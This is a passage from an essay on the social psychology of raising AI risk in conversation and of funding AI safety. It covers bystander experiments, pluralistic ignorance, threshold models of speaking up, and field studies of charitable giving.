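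*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) offers some evidence about how much explaining the argument takes. The researchers used a group of language models to list the premises behind 1,943 conclusions about AI risk from guests on Lex Fridman's long-form interview podcast, and two people checked the results for a sample of thirty speakers. An argument typically had about five premises. Pessimistic conclusions rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones (an average of 5.85 versus 5.47), and pessimists used more than neutral speakers even after the researchers controlled for topic, profession, gender and date. The researchers wondered whether pessimists on the show felt they had more to prove.

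For 76 per cent of the conclusions, speakers also left out at least one premise that the argument depended on. They most often left out definitions and value judgements, perhaps because they thought these were obvious. Fridman's guests are mostly experts with hours to talk, so someone explaining AI risk over dinner, with people interrupting, probably leaves out more.

The structure of an argument matters as well as its length. Koçak and colleagues compared LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence. LeCun gave three separate arguments that people can manage the dangers, so a critic who refutes one still has two to answer. Yampolskiy made a single nested argument, which a listener can reject entirely by rejecting any necessary step.

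Haggstrom has found that agreeing to talk about solutions doesn't help much. His friends then ask about China, Trump and market forces. He considers these fair but very hard questions, and says that even a moderately clever person playing devil's advocate is likely to win the argument. They conclude that he has no workable plan and wonder why he keeps bringing the subject up. But the danger could still be real even if he has no plan for dealing with it.

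Confidence can backfire too. A reader who largely agreed with Soares warned against treating a belief as obvious when it isn't obvious to the listener. She may wonder whether the speaker takes her for an idiot, and she no longer has an easy chance to say that it isn't obvious to her.

### How the mood sours

Haggstrom's friends are usually kind when he talks about AI risk, which annoys him. The darker his account gets, the more sympathy they show, and they may tell him that it must be tough to live with such a fear. Eventually he senses that they are trying to help with his state of mind instead of discussing a danger to everyone, because they don't think the danger is real.

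To be fair to them, he imagines the reverse case, in which a deeply religious friend fears that a sibling will burn in hell for being in a same-sex relationship and asks him for advice that takes hell's existence as given. He doubts he could answer without condescension. One of his readers thought that arguing for AI risk looks like evangelism to outsiders. A listener who doesn't share the faith sympathises with the evangelist without taking the doctrine seriously, and becomes less kind if he persists.

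An awkward conversation matters more at a family holiday, because everyone will meet again next year. In *A personal letter on transformative AI*, a staff member at Coefficient Giving, which makes grants for AI safety, describes going home for Passover and feeling unable to have normal conversations without mentioning how drastically he thought things could change. He told his family in a letter. A reader replied that he could relate because he had recently "ruined Greek Easter". Another advocate keeps quiet around young children and at happy occasions, reasoning that nobody will keep inviting people who always spoil the good times.

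Part of the friction may arise because the speaker seems virtuous. In *Do-Gooder Derogation*, Minson and Monin (2011) studied how meat-eaters react to vegetarians. They argued that people belittle those who act on moral grounds because they expect such people to look down on them.

In the first study, 47 meat-eating students rated the morality of various people on a scale from −3 to +3 and wrote three words they associated with vegetarians. The students saw little moral difference between vegetarians (0.53) and non-vegetarians (0.21). They expected vegetarians to see a much larger difference, rating themselves at 2.02 and non-vegetarians at −0.87. Forty-seven per cent of the students wrote at least one negative word, such as "preachy" or "self-righteous". The more superior a student expected vegetarians to feel, the more negative the student's words were (r = −0.52).

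People who already dislike vegetarians might also assume the worst about what vegetarians think of them, so the correlation alone doesn't show which came first. In the second study, the researchers therefore randomly assigned 255 students to rate vegetarians on traits such as kindness and intelligence either before or after considering how vegetarians would judge them. On a seven-point scale where higher scores were worse, students who considered the judgement first gave an average rating of 3.79, and the others gave 3.62, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Thinking about being judged made students rate vegetarians a little less favourably, though both averages were slightly on the favourable side of the midpoint.

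The students' fears were also exaggerated. In a follow-up survey of 67 people, meat-eaters expected vegetarians to rate their morality at −1.14, but vegetarians actually rated it at −0.33.

Nobody appears to have run these studies with AI safety in place of vegetarianism. One important difference is that the students ate meat themselves, whereas few listeners build AI, so a warning about AI needn't accuse them of anything. In an earlier experiment that Minson and Monin describe, students who had already done a racially loaded task disliked a peer who had refused to do it, but observers who hadn't done the task liked him. By analogy, an engineer at an AI company has more reason than a nurse to feel accused by a warning about AI.

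Any reproach most listeners feel would come from the moral mission that accompanies the warning. A mother whose son wants to help others as much as possible may wonder what he thinks of her job. Haggstrom has sometimes made the reproach explicit by telling friends that they have as much reason as he does to work towards a solution. At least once when he said this, the conversation turned sour.

One unexpected result suggests that people who react with hostility can still be influenced by the message. The students who first thought about vegetarians' disapproval rated vegetarians more harshly, but then defended meat-eating slightly less than the others did. Minson and Monin speculated that people feel less need to resist a message after putting down the messenger, but called for more research. Similarly, someone who responds to AI risk with a *Terminator* joke may still think about the subject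 later.

### When a polite dismissal is reasonable

Most of these accounts come from the people who raised AI risk, so they tend to treat a listener's doubts as a psychological problem. One of Haggstrom's readers guessed that most people who deny any risk have an irrational, subconscious motive. Another disagreed, and described an open-minded philosophy professor whose doubts took long discussions to answer. The professor still hadn't accepted the answers to his harder doubts, and he already had students and coworkers trying to convince him of strange things.

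*AI Safety* (2024) is a rare account from the sceptic's side. The writer agreed with two worried acquaintances about what AI could do at the time, but found superintelligence hard to reason about and doubted that any system would greatly outperform groups of people such as companies. The writer also expected AI systems that worked together to run into friction, much as people do. The main objection was that the argument relied on predictions, which the writer thought people were very bad at making.

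The experts on Fridman's podcast divided in much the same way. Opposing sides disagreed about what will happen and what causes what, but rarely about present facts. Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and judged that 82 per cent of the pairs about existential risk contradicted each other, compared with 37 per cent of those about jobs. They also cite an earlier project in which experts with opposing views discussed their differences for several months and barely moved closer together, so a layperson can't be expected to settle the matter in one conversation.

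Even people who want to believe the experts struggle to know what to think. In *An appeal to people who are smarter than me please help me*, a frightened layperson compares reading the experts' forecasts to getting diagnoses from about 30 different doctors. Friends and family were no help because they thought the whole thing was ridiculous.

People who can't tell a sound argument from a clever bad one have good reason not to change their lives over either. Rationalists call this attitude "epistemic learned helplessness". It protects people from the persuasive arguments of cults and investment frauds, but it also leads them to dismiss true warnings just as readily.

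Listeners may also ask what the speaker gains from the warning. *AI Risks* (2023), an essay about the rival camps in the AI debate, urges readers to consider the ideologies and motives behind the warnings. A person who works in AI safety earns a living from the belief that AI is dangerous, and has friends who share it. That is a reason to seek a second opinion from someone with less at stake. It doesn't settle whether the belief is true, because people also earn a living from working on real dangers, as cancer researchers do.

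Some listeners share the *Economist*'s distrust of arguments that rest on a tiny chance of extinction. In the extreme case, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises or threatens something so enormous that, on a naive calculation, you should hand over your wallet however unlikely he is to be telling the truth. Since people can argue this way about almost anything, ignoring such arguments is a sensible habit. Soares agrees that these arguments do damage, and says that hardly anyone who has studied AI risk thinks the chance is really small. His readers corrected him by citing a well-known critic who had put the chance at around 1 per cent.

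Soares suggests asking dismissive people what they know that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI labs don't. This is a good question for someone who is certain there is no danger, but someone who is only doubtful can reply that LeCun, a Turing Award winner, is doubtful too.

A listener can reasonably say that she can't judge the argument and won't give money to the cause on the strength of it. The view that there is nothing to worry about is harder to defend. Suppose she hears a five-step argument for extinction and gives each step a 50 per cent chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The whole argument then has about a 3 per cent chance of being right, which would be an alarming risk of failure for a bridge or an aeroplane. She can get much closer to zero by doubting the steps more heavily, as LeCun does, but then she should be able to say which steps she doubts and why, not just that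 the conclusion seems absurd.

A reader of the Passover letter disagreed without condescension by offering to bet up to $10,000 against AI transforming the world soon. Such a bet shows that the sceptic takes the claim seriously enough to risk money against it. But it has to be about how quickly AI advances, because nobody could collect on a bet about extinction.

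## Why shared worry can stay unspoken

Many conversations about AI risk never start. Two colleagues can read the same alarming article on the way to work, and each can decide not to mention it because the other seems calm. Each takes the other's silence as evidence about the danger, even though the other is silent for the same reason.

Judging a danger by how others react is usually sensible. A nervous passenger on a bumpy flight looks at the cabin crew, who have been through many. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (Sparkman, Geiger and Weber, 2022) cites research suggesting that people rely heavily on others' reactions to recognise a threat that is complex or not immediate. Climate change and AI risk both fit that description. But this method fails when the others know no more than the person watching them and are also looking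 around for cues.

### The smoke-filled room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire, then piped smoke into the room through a vent. Some students sat alone, some sat with two actors told to look unconcerned, and some sat in groups of three real participants. Seventy-five per cent of those alone reported the smoke, but only 10 per cent of those with the actors did. In five of the eight groups of three, nobody reported it, even when it was thick enough to make them cough.

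A group of three should be more likely to report smoke than one person, because any of the three can raise the alarm. If each had been as likely to act as a student alone, the chance of none of them reporting it would have been 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or under 2 per cent. Only three of the eight groups reported the smoke, when almost all should have. The sample is small, but luck can't plausibly explain so large a shortfall.

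Grace (2021), who researches the future of AI, distinguishes two explanations of the result in an essay on the experiment. The students may have been worried but unwilling to look frightened in front of strangers, or the others' calm may have stopped them from seeing the smoke as dangerous. The second is closer to what Latané and Darley believed. Students who stayed tended to say afterwards that they had thought it probably wasn't smoke, which fits the second explanation, though an embarrassed person might say the same.

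When nobody at a dinner seems worried about AI, the calm of the others may have removed each guest's worry, or the guests may be worried and ashamed to show it. Most Americans tell pollsters in private that they are concerned about AI, so calm company evidently hasn't removed the worry altogether. But many of them may feel it only when a pollster brings up the subject, whereas Latané and Darley's students had smoke in front of them.

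In most later experiments, people were also slower to act in company. FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, a teaching summary, cites a 1981 review of 56 comparisons. In 48 of them, people who were alone helped more than people in company. Part of the reason is that people in a group assume someone else will deal with the problem, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility.

*Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier ones) which found that the bystander effect does not hold in violent or dangerous emergencies. The presence of others could even make people more likely to step in. In CCTV footage of public aggression from three countries, bystanders intervened in nine out of ten incidents. A likely reason is that a fight is hard to mistake for anything else, while smoke from a vent might be steam. AI risk is more like the smoke, because even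 experts disagree about whether the danger is real.

### The fire alarm argument

In 2017 Yudkowsky used the experiment to explain why people weren't acting on the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly a person's range of abilities. He favoured the embarrassment explanation and supported it by comparing smoke with fire alarms. An alarm is weak evidence of a fire, and Yudkowsky could not remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a real fire. Smoke from under a door is much stronger evidence, yet people hesitate over smoke and walk out when they hear an alarm. If doubt about the fire made them hesitate, they should hesitate even more over the alarm.

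Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm works by making it acceptable to leave. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, a condition called common knowledge, so nobody looks foolish by walking out. He then argued that no development would make the danger of AGI so publicly obvious that people could act on it without embarrassment, and that anyone waiting for such an alarm would wait until it was too late.

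Grace accepted that embarrassment probably makes people less cautious but doubted that fire alarms solve this problem. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the people surrounded by actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was ringing. She also discussed a 1979 fire in a Woolworths store that killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. She wasn't sure that social pressure explained those deaths.

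Grace suggests that when an alarm does help, it may be because it gives a cautious person something to point to. If someone gets up because she thinks she smells smoke, she is relying on her own judgement, and her housemates may think her silly. A ringing alarm gives her a reason that doesn't depend on that judgement. Evidence of this kind can build up gradually, without a single event that everybody witnesses.

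Grace therefore expected concern about AI to grow slowly, as evidence accumulated and a few people risked embarrassment by speaking early. According to a summary in *Beyond fire alarms*, she found no single moment when it became acceptable to worry about climate change, the ozone hole, COVID or nuclear weapons, though people took considerable precautions against all four.

Events since then fit her account better than the idea that the public does nothing until an alarm sounds. ChatGPT, the 2023 statement by AI scientists and executives, and the resignations of 2026 each made the subject easier to raise, though none of them settled the matter. Yudkowsky's narrower claim has held up better. The Hugging Face hack in July 2026 was about as close to an alarm as could be expected, yet two months later hardly any Americans named technology as the country's most important problem.

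The disagreement affects what a worried person should do. On Yudkowsky's account, she has to act on the present evidence because a better moment won't come. On Grace's, she can correct for a known bias. If being around others makes people too calm, she should take the danger somewhat more seriously than those around her appear to, and keep adjusting as the evidence changes.

### The spiral of silence

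The smoke experiment lasted a few minutes, but Noelle-Neumann's 1974 article *The Spiral of Silence* described how silence could spread through a whole society over months or years. She argued that people fear isolation, so they keep track of which opinions seem to be gaining ground. Those who think they are outnumbered say less. Their silence makes their opinion look rarer than it is, which discourages more and more of the others who hold it from speaking.

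AURA Lab's *spiral of silence*, a university summary of the theory of that name, traces it to a puzzle about the 1965 West German election. The two main parties were level in voters' intentions, but expectations about which would win swung sharply. Noelle-Neumann put this down to a change in which side seemed to have more support. The summary also describes an office where several colleagues dislike a new initiative, but each takes the others' silence as agreement and nods along, so the plan appears to have unanimous support.

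The theory is plausible, but the effect it predicts is small. *The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited* (2018) pooled 66 studies of whether people speak up more about politics when they think others agree with them, and found a weak relationship on average. The support someone expects is therefore a poor predictor of whether she will speak. Her interest in the subject or how well she knows the people she is with may matter more. A worried person who keeps quiet about AI may have nothing new to say, or may prefer to talk about something else.

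### A table of ten

Even a weak reluctance to speak first can silence a group if nobody happens to go second. The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained why with a model in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before she will.

Suppose ten guests at a dinner are all privately worried about AI, but each has a threshold, the number of others who must speak before they will. The thresholds run from 0 to 9, with one guest at each. The guest with a threshold of 0 raises the subject unprompted, and the guest with a threshold of 1 then joins in. Two voices are enough for the third guest, and so on, until all ten have admitted by the end of the meal that they are worried.

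Suppose the guest who needed to hear one other person now needs to hear two. The first guest still speaks, but nobody at the table will join in after a single voice, so the other nine stay silent. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, and all ten guests are as worried as before.

A visitor would probably think the first table was full of activists and the second had one crank among nine sceptics. The first guest at the second table might think so too, and be less willing to raise the subject next time. He would be wrong about the others, but he could only find that out by asking them one by one.

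In this model, a small change in one guest's reluctance can matter more than a large change in another's. At the second table, cutting the shyest guest's threshold from 9 to 3 changes nothing, but cutting another guest's from 2 to 1 gets everyone talking. Seating one more person who would raise the subject unprompted has the same effect. Someone who wants the subject discussed may therefore do better to bring a friend who agrees with him than to prepare a better speech.

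The model leaves out the jokes and vague remarks people use to test the mood before committing themselves, and the possibility that a sceptic may speak too. People also don't know their own thresholds, so researchers can't easily measure them. The example shows that people at a table can be worried even when nobody says so, but it can't show how common this is.

### Misjudging the majority

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group misjudge what most of the others privately think. Researchers can measure it by asking people for their own opinion and what share of others they think hold it, then comparing the answers.

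Sparkman and colleagues asked 6,119 American adults to guess how many Americans worry about climate change and how many support four climate policies. They compared the guesses with polls that a Yale University programme had run that year through the same survey company, using the same wording for the policies. In the polls, 66 per cent of Americans were worried about climate change, but the average guess was 43 per cent. Guesses about support for the policies were at least as far off. Depending on the question, between 79 and 88 per cent of the sample guessed too low.

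Democrats, Republicans and independents all underestimated the support, as did residents of every state. Republicans' guesses were 5 to 12 points lower than Democrats'. People judged their own state no more accurately than the whole country, so living among the people they were judging doesn't seem to have helped. Among people with similar politics, those who lived in more conservative places or followed conservative news made lower guesses. This evidence is preliminary, because a survey taken at one time can't show whether the place or the news caused the lower guesses.

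A team of psychologists found similar misjudgements on a subject closer to AI risk. In eight studies published in 2025, with 6,464 participants in total, they asked Americans about measures to protect future generations, such as official bodies that represent people not yet born. They measured support in one national sample of 1,000 adults and asked a second sample of the same size to estimate it. Both parties' supporters favoured the measures, and Americans greatly underestimated how many others did. The researchers suggested that people have little to base a guess on when they rarely discuss a subject, and that they might take government inaction as a sign that the public doesn't care. Both explanations could also apply to AI.

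Part of the error may come not from social pressure but from people being bad at estimating proportions in general. *Rethinking pluralistic ignorance*, by Kevin Tiede, Katharina Maur and Cornelia Betsch, reports five experiments that tested this with 5,081 people in Germany and the United States. *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) describes the first, in which the researchers asked participants whether they would give 1 per cent of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, then let them do it. Thirty-seven per cent said yes and 4 per cent gave. Participants slightly underestimated how many had said yes and greatly overestimated how many had given.

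| Opinion or action | Actual share | Average guess | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support building renewable energy on public land | 80% | 43% | Sparkman and colleagues |
| Support a carbon tax | 67% | 37% | Sparkman and colleagues |
| Worry about climate change | 66% | 43% | Sparkman and colleagues |
| Say they would give 1% of income to WWF | 37% | 34% | Milligan |
| Give it | 4% | 23% | Milligan |

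Tiede and his colleagues think that people pull their guesses towards the middle of the scale, so they underestimate large shares and overestimate small ones. A pull towards 50 per cent can't fully explain Sparkman's results, because the average guesses were below 50 when the true figures were well above it. The pull may be towards a lower number. A straight line through the two WWF results gives a guess of about 44 per cent for a true share of 66 per cent, almost exactly what Sparkman and colleagues found for worry. For the climate policies, though, the actual guesses were 4 to 7 points below the line. Two results are a weak basis for a line, and the surveys differed in many ways, but the comparison suggests that ordinary estimation errors could explain much of the gap.

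If so, people misjudge what most others think even when no one hides an opinion. A worried person may still keep quiet because she thinks she is in a minority, but her mistake doesn't prove that the others are keeping quiet for the same reason.

### Strict and permissive cultures

Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026), in *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, give another reason why the misjudgement needn't involve silence or lies. They built a mathematical model of a population choosing between an old norm and a new one. Each person can speak for the new norm (*x* = 1), speak for the old one (*x* = −1) or stay silent (*x* = 0), and picks whichever gives the highest value of

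*u* = *bx* − *c*|*x*| + *k*₁*yx* + *k*₂*ỹx*

Here *b* is the benefit of supporting the new norm, and *c* is what a person loses by speaking at all. Her private attitude is *y*, and *ỹ* is her estimate of others' average attitude. Both range from −1 (firmly for the old norm) to 1 (firmly for the new). The weight *k*₁ is how much she cares about being true to herself, and *k*₂ is how much she cares about fitting in. Silence always scores zero.

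Suppose the new norm is to treat AI as a serious danger, and a guest is fairly worried (*y* = 0.6) but thinks the rest of the table is not (*ỹ* = −0.4). With invented values of 0.5 for both weights, 0.3 for the cost and no benefit, speaking up scores (0.5 × 0.6) + (0.5 × −0.4) − 0.3 = −0.2, so she stays silent. If she learned that the others were mildly worried too (*ỹ* = 0.4), the score would rise to 0.2 and she would speak. She would also speak if the cost fell to 0.05, even if she still thought the others were not worried.

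Gavrilets and colleagues then let attitudes and beliefs change over thousands of rounds. People can't see a private change of mind until it alters what someone does, so their beliefs about others lag behind real opinion even when everyone who speaks is honest. Misjudgement of others' views peaks while opinion is changing, then fades. The peak comes sooner and is higher in loose cultures, which tolerate deviance, than in tight cultures, where norms are strict and the misjudgement lasts longer.

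They recommend changing attitudes in a loose culture by making the benefits of the new norm clear, and in a tight one, making it less risky to speak, for instance through anonymity or legal protection. Some workplaces may resemble tight cultures, and an employee of an AI company who fears for her job probably needs protection more than a poll. Applying the model to workplaces goes beyond its scope, which is whole societies. The model is also a simulation, and its authors chose how strictness affects each weight based on theory, without fitting it to data.

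It does give a reason to expect a gap on AI. American liberals have grown much more worried about AI since 2023, and their friends' impressions of them may not have caught up. Sparkman and colleagues mention that perceptions of public opinion can similarly lag decades behind actual opinion when opinion has changed but policy hasn't.

### Do people misjudge each other about AI?

The most direct evidence suggests that people overestimate, rather than underestimate, how hostile others are to AI. *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (2026) reports an online survey of 309 people and three laboratory experiments with about 250 participants each. People consistently underestimated how positive others were about AI, and this made them less willing to adopt it themselves.

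On that evidence, a worried person would, if anything, overestimate how much others will sympathise when she criticises AI. But the study was about adopting AI, and someone can use a chatbot while fearing what its successors will do. People may underestimate both the enthusiasm and the fear that others feel, especially if they rarely discuss either.

None of these studies measured people's estimates of how many others worry about an AI catastrophe, so pluralistic ignorance about AI risk is only a reasonable guess. Some anecdotes support it, such as Soares's dinner with the elected official, but stories like that get retold because they are surprising, so they may not be typical.

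A pollster could fill the gap by adding one question. After asking people whether they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, as Quinnipiac did, the pollster would ask them to estimate what percentage of Americans said yes. Another question could ask about their own family or colleagues, whose opinions matter more to someone deciding whether to raise the subject at dinner.

Whether people underestimate how many others worry about AI probably depends on how the survey question is worded. If they guess about AI as they do about the climate, they would underestimate the size of the large majority who told Quinnipiac they were concerned. But they might guess correctly, or too high, about the much smaller share of voters who think extinction from AI is likely. So a person with mild worries may underestimate how many people share them, while someone convinced that AI will probably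 kill everyone may be right to think that she is in the minority.

### Does correcting the mistake help?

If people keep quiet because they underestimate how many others agree with them, telling them the true figure should help. In the research on future generations, participants who learned how many others supported the measures reported more support themselves.

In their last two experiments, Tiede and his colleagues tested the same remedy on donations to WWF. They told one group that 68 per cent of people were willing to give 1 per cent of their income, told another that only 4 per cent had given, and told a third nothing. The first group said they were more willing to donate, but the three groups did not clearly differ in how much they gave.

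The University of Exeter's *Learning about public consensus on climate change does little to boost people’s support for action* describes a study based on German data. Accurate information corrected people's mistakes about public support, but on its own it didn't meaningfully change their beliefs or what they intended to do.

The donation result makes a large effect unlikely but doesn't rule out a modest one. When about 4 per cent of people give, researchers need around 1,900 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise to 6 per cent. Even if all 5,081 participants had taken part in those two experiments, each group would have had fewer than 1,700. Tiede told Milligan that more people might act if they had more time and could choose where their money went.

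Donating also differs from speaking because people can do it in private. A donor can give no matter what her friends think, so learning that they agree with her removes no obstacle, whereas someone who brings up AI at dinner depends on their reaction. Madalina Vlasceanu, a Stanford researcher who was not involved in the study, told Milligan that visible behaviour, such as protesting, might influence people more than private acts like donating. She also thought people might need to hear about a norm repeatedly, or experience it themselves, before it affected them.

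These experiments also gave people the figure privately. Each participant learned what others thought, but had no reason to believe that her friends had learned it too. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, a fire alarm matters because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, and a private figure lacks this effect. A guest who has read that most Americans worry about AI may still expect blank looks if she mentions it. If the host reads the poll aloud, all the guests know that the others have heard it, and the next person to speak can simply comment on the poll.

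## How communities decide which causes deserve donations

Participants in the WWF experiments decided on their own whether to give, without being asked by anyone they knew. Outside the laboratory, people often give after a friend, colleague or fellow churchgoer asks them to. People mostly ask on behalf of causes their own circle already accepts. Someone whose friends support the local hospice may be asked to donate to it every year but never be asked to donate to AI safety.

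### Asking comes first

Bekkers and Wiepking (2007), in *Generosity and Philanthropy*, reviewed almost 500 studies of charitable giving and sorted the reasons for giving into eight mechanisms. Donors have to know that a need exists (awareness), and someone usually has to ask them (solicitation). They weigh the costs and benefits of a gift. They may care about the people it helps (altruism), what others will think of them (reputation), or feeling good (psychological benefits). The cause may fit their values, and they want to believe the gift will make a difference (efficacy). The journal version, *A literature review of empirical studies of philanthropy* (2011), keeps the same eight mechanisms.

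Religious giving is an example of how being asked can affect how much people donate. In most surveys, churchgoers give more, often to secular charities as well. Their beliefs may not fully explain this. Bekkers and Wiepking cite a Dutch survey that found Protestants gave more to religious causes because they received more requests and felt more pressure to meet their group's standards. In several experiments where people could donate in a non-religious setting, religious participants gave no more than others.

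Bekkers has since checked which findings about giving hold up when other researchers repeat the studies. Lake (2026), in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, describes the resulting working paper, which has not yet been peer reviewed. Fewer than 1 per cent of publications on giving were replications, and about 60 per cent of those agreed with the original. Asking people face to face and making gifts cheaper, for example by matching them, both reliably raised more money. Publicly recognising donors did not reliably increase giving and sometimes reduced it.

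The evidence that people copy the size of each other's gifts is mixed. Sarah Smith, Frank Windmeijer and Edmund Wright studied the online pages on which London Marathon runners collect sponsorship. When the earlier gifts on a page averaged £10 more, the next donor gave about £2.50 more. But Lake reports that when researchers repeated experiments that told people what most others give, the effects were much weaker or absent. The results may differ because a runner's sponsors usually know the runner and may know each other, while a message about "most people" concerns strangers.

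Requests from people one knows also seem to bring in more than requests from strangers. In *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) asked 144 people near Chicago about their donations over the past year. Seventy-six per cent said they had given after a request through a channel such as their employer or friends, compared with 53 per cent by post, 40 per cent at the door and 28 per cent by phone. With each answer capped at $1,000 because two people claimed enormous gifts, people gave an average of $295 through the first group of channels and $26 to door-to-door collectors. The first group includes more than friends, so the survey doesn't measure how much friends alone account for.

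### What it costs to refuse

A person may give because she likes giving or because she dislikes saying no. DellaVigna and colleagues built a model that allows for both. In a simplified version, which leaves out gifts by post and what other people give, a householder at her door chooses the gift *g* that gives her the highest value of

*U* = *u*(*W* − *g*) + *av*(*g*) − *s*(*g*)

*W* is her wealth, so the first term is what her remaining money is worth to her. The second is her satisfaction from giving. It depends on how much she cares about the charity (*a*), and each extra dollar adds less than the one before. The third is the social cost of giving too little in front of the collector:

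*s*(*g*) = *S* × (*m* − *g*) if *g* is less than *m*, and 0 otherwise

Here *m* is the smallest gift that feels respectable, and *S* is her discomfort for each dollar she falls short. She feels none of this discomfort if she isn't at home. We would therefore expect people who like giving to make sure they are home when they know a collector is coming, and people who only dislike refusing to make sure they are out.

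To find out which happens, the researchers sent collectors, most of them students, to 7,668 households in wealthy towns around Chicago in 2008. Some collected for La Rabida, a well-known local children's hospital, and others for the East Carolina Hazard Center, an out-of-state research centre that few residents had heard of. Some households had no warning. Others found a flyer on the doorknob the day before with the hour of the visit, and some flyers had a box to tick if they did not want to be disturbed.

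Without a flyer, 41 per cent of households opened the door. The plain flyer cut that share by about a tenth, and the flyer with the tick box cut it by almost a quarter. The plain flyer did not reduce giving, perhaps because it attracted some willing donors while driving others away. The flyer with the tick box reduced the share of households that gave from 7 per cent to about 5 per cent for the hospital, and from 5 per cent to about 3 per cent for the hazard centre. Nearly all of the fall was in gifts of $10 or less.

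The flyer doesn't seem to have just made the charities look bad, because larger gifts would then have fallen too, and they didn't. It also seems unlikely that people wanted to give without spending time with a collector, because they could have given by post or online and only one of the 7,668 households did.

In a companion experiment, the researchers measured how readily people arranged to be at home when they would be paid to answer a survey. From this they estimated the cost of refusing a collector at $3.75 for the hospital and $1.44 for the hazard centre, though the second estimate was only marginally significant.

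Suppose $10 is the smallest respectable gift, and a householder gets 80 cents' worth of satisfaction from each of the first ten dollars she gives, whichever charity receives them. If no collector visits, she gives nothing, because she would rather keep the money. When the hospital's collector visits, the awkwardness of refusing him would feel as bad as losing $3.75. Giving $10 brings her $8 of satisfaction and leaves her only $2 worse off, so she gives and wishes he hadn't come. Refusing the hazard centre's collector is less awkward, equivalent to losing $1.44, so she gives him nothing, even though she likes the two charities equally.

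DellaVigna and colleagues estimated that three-quarters of the people they approached felt no altruism towards the charities, and that half of those who gave would have preferred to avoid the visit. On average, a visit for the hospital left the household $1.10 worse off, and one for the hazard centre left it 44 cents worse off. These figures concern one extra request, and a household that turned a collector away may have given generously elsewhere. People may also choose their main charities for different reasons.

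AI safety is probably closer to the hazard centre than to the hospital, since few people would be embarrassed to refuse a collector for research on superintelligence. Some would be more embarrassed if a neighbour saw them give. The model leaves out this embarrassment about giving, which would reduce gifts further.

### Prestige among wealthy donors

On their publisher's blog, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) guessed that their results would also apply to charity banquets and auctions, where the pressure to give is high, but less to fundraising letters. Wealthy people go to more of these events than most. For *Why the Wealthy Give* (1995), the sociologist Francie Ostrower interviewed nearly a hundred donors in the New York City area and found that they had made philanthropy into a way of life that served the social and cultural life of their class. Education and culture were especially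 popular, and causes formed a "prestige hierarchy", in which some brought a donor more standing than others. According to UK Fundraising's summary of the book, a seat on the board of a great museum or opera house showed that its holder had been accepted into high society.

Donors who defined themselves by religion, ethnicity or gender were more likely to depart from this hierarchy. They presumably had a second circle with its own idea of a worthy cause. A technology founder who gives to AI safety may have such a circle too. He may be following his friends' taste as closely as the patrons of an opera house follow theirs, even though he looks eccentric beside them.

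Interviews show how donors understand their own giving, but they can't show what donors would have supported if their friends had different tastes, and Ostrower's interviews are three decades old. Bekkers's doubts about reputation do not really contradict her, because seeing one's name in a list of donors is a small reward compared with years of dinners and committee meetings among people one wants to know.

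### What makes a cause easy to accept

DellaVigna and colleagues also asked Chicago-area residents to rank five charities from 1 (least liked) to 5 (most liked). La Rabida came first with an average of 3.95, followed by Donate Life, which promotes organ donation, with 3.79. Seattle Children's Hospital scored 3.47, the Chicago Historical Society 2.96 and the hazard centre 2.54. When residents could direct a sponsor's dollar to one of the five, 147 of 255 chose La Rabida and 7 chose the hazard centre. Being local helped, since La Rabida beat the hospital in Seattle. But Seattle Children's Hospital also beat the Chicago Historical Society, so the kind of charity mattered too.

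People seem to accept a cause more easily when they can picture whom it helps, have a personal or local tie to it, recognise the kind of organisation behind it, and can see what their money did. The table compares four causes on these features, based on judgement rather than measurement.

| | Medical research | The arts | Nuclear disarmament | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People a donor can picture | Patients | Audiences and performers | Survivors of past bombings, but mostly future victims | Mostly future victims |
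| Personal or local tie | Very common | Common | Rare | Rare outside technology |
| Familiar kind of organisation | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Result a donor can see | New treatments, after years | Immediate | Treaties, but not the wars they prevent | Hardly any |

AI safety does badly on all four. Extinction would kill everyone, so a donor has no particular person to picture. This may matter less than fundraisers assume, since according to Lake, the "identifiable victim effect", the claim that one named beneficiary raises more money than statistics do, failed to hold up in field experiments. Still, a donor to AI safety first has to imagine an AI takeover, whereas a sick child is already familiar to anyone giving to a hospital.

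People also have few personal ties to AI safety. Nearly everyone has a relative who has been seriously ill, but most people have never met an AI safety researcher. The field has also given the public little to do. Campos and Schiff point out that it presented AI risk early on as a technical problem for researchers, whereas campaigners presented climate change and animal welfare as social problems. A person worried about animals can eat less meat, but one worried about superintelligence can't help much with the computer science.

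The worst problem for donors is judging results. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) once granted $30 million to OpenAI, and Campos and Schiff describe a long argument about that grant. Some people in the field think it sped up a dangerous technology. Others reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given the funder a say in how seriously the company took safety. If specialists disagree about whether a grant that large did good or harm, a small donor has little hope of finding out what her own donation did.

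Other causes attract donations without some of these features. People who sponsor a run for cancer research may wait twenty years for a treatment, or never see one, but they give because they know someone who had cancer and consider research charities normal to support. Donations to the arts don't help victims, but donors can attend the opening night and meet their friends there.

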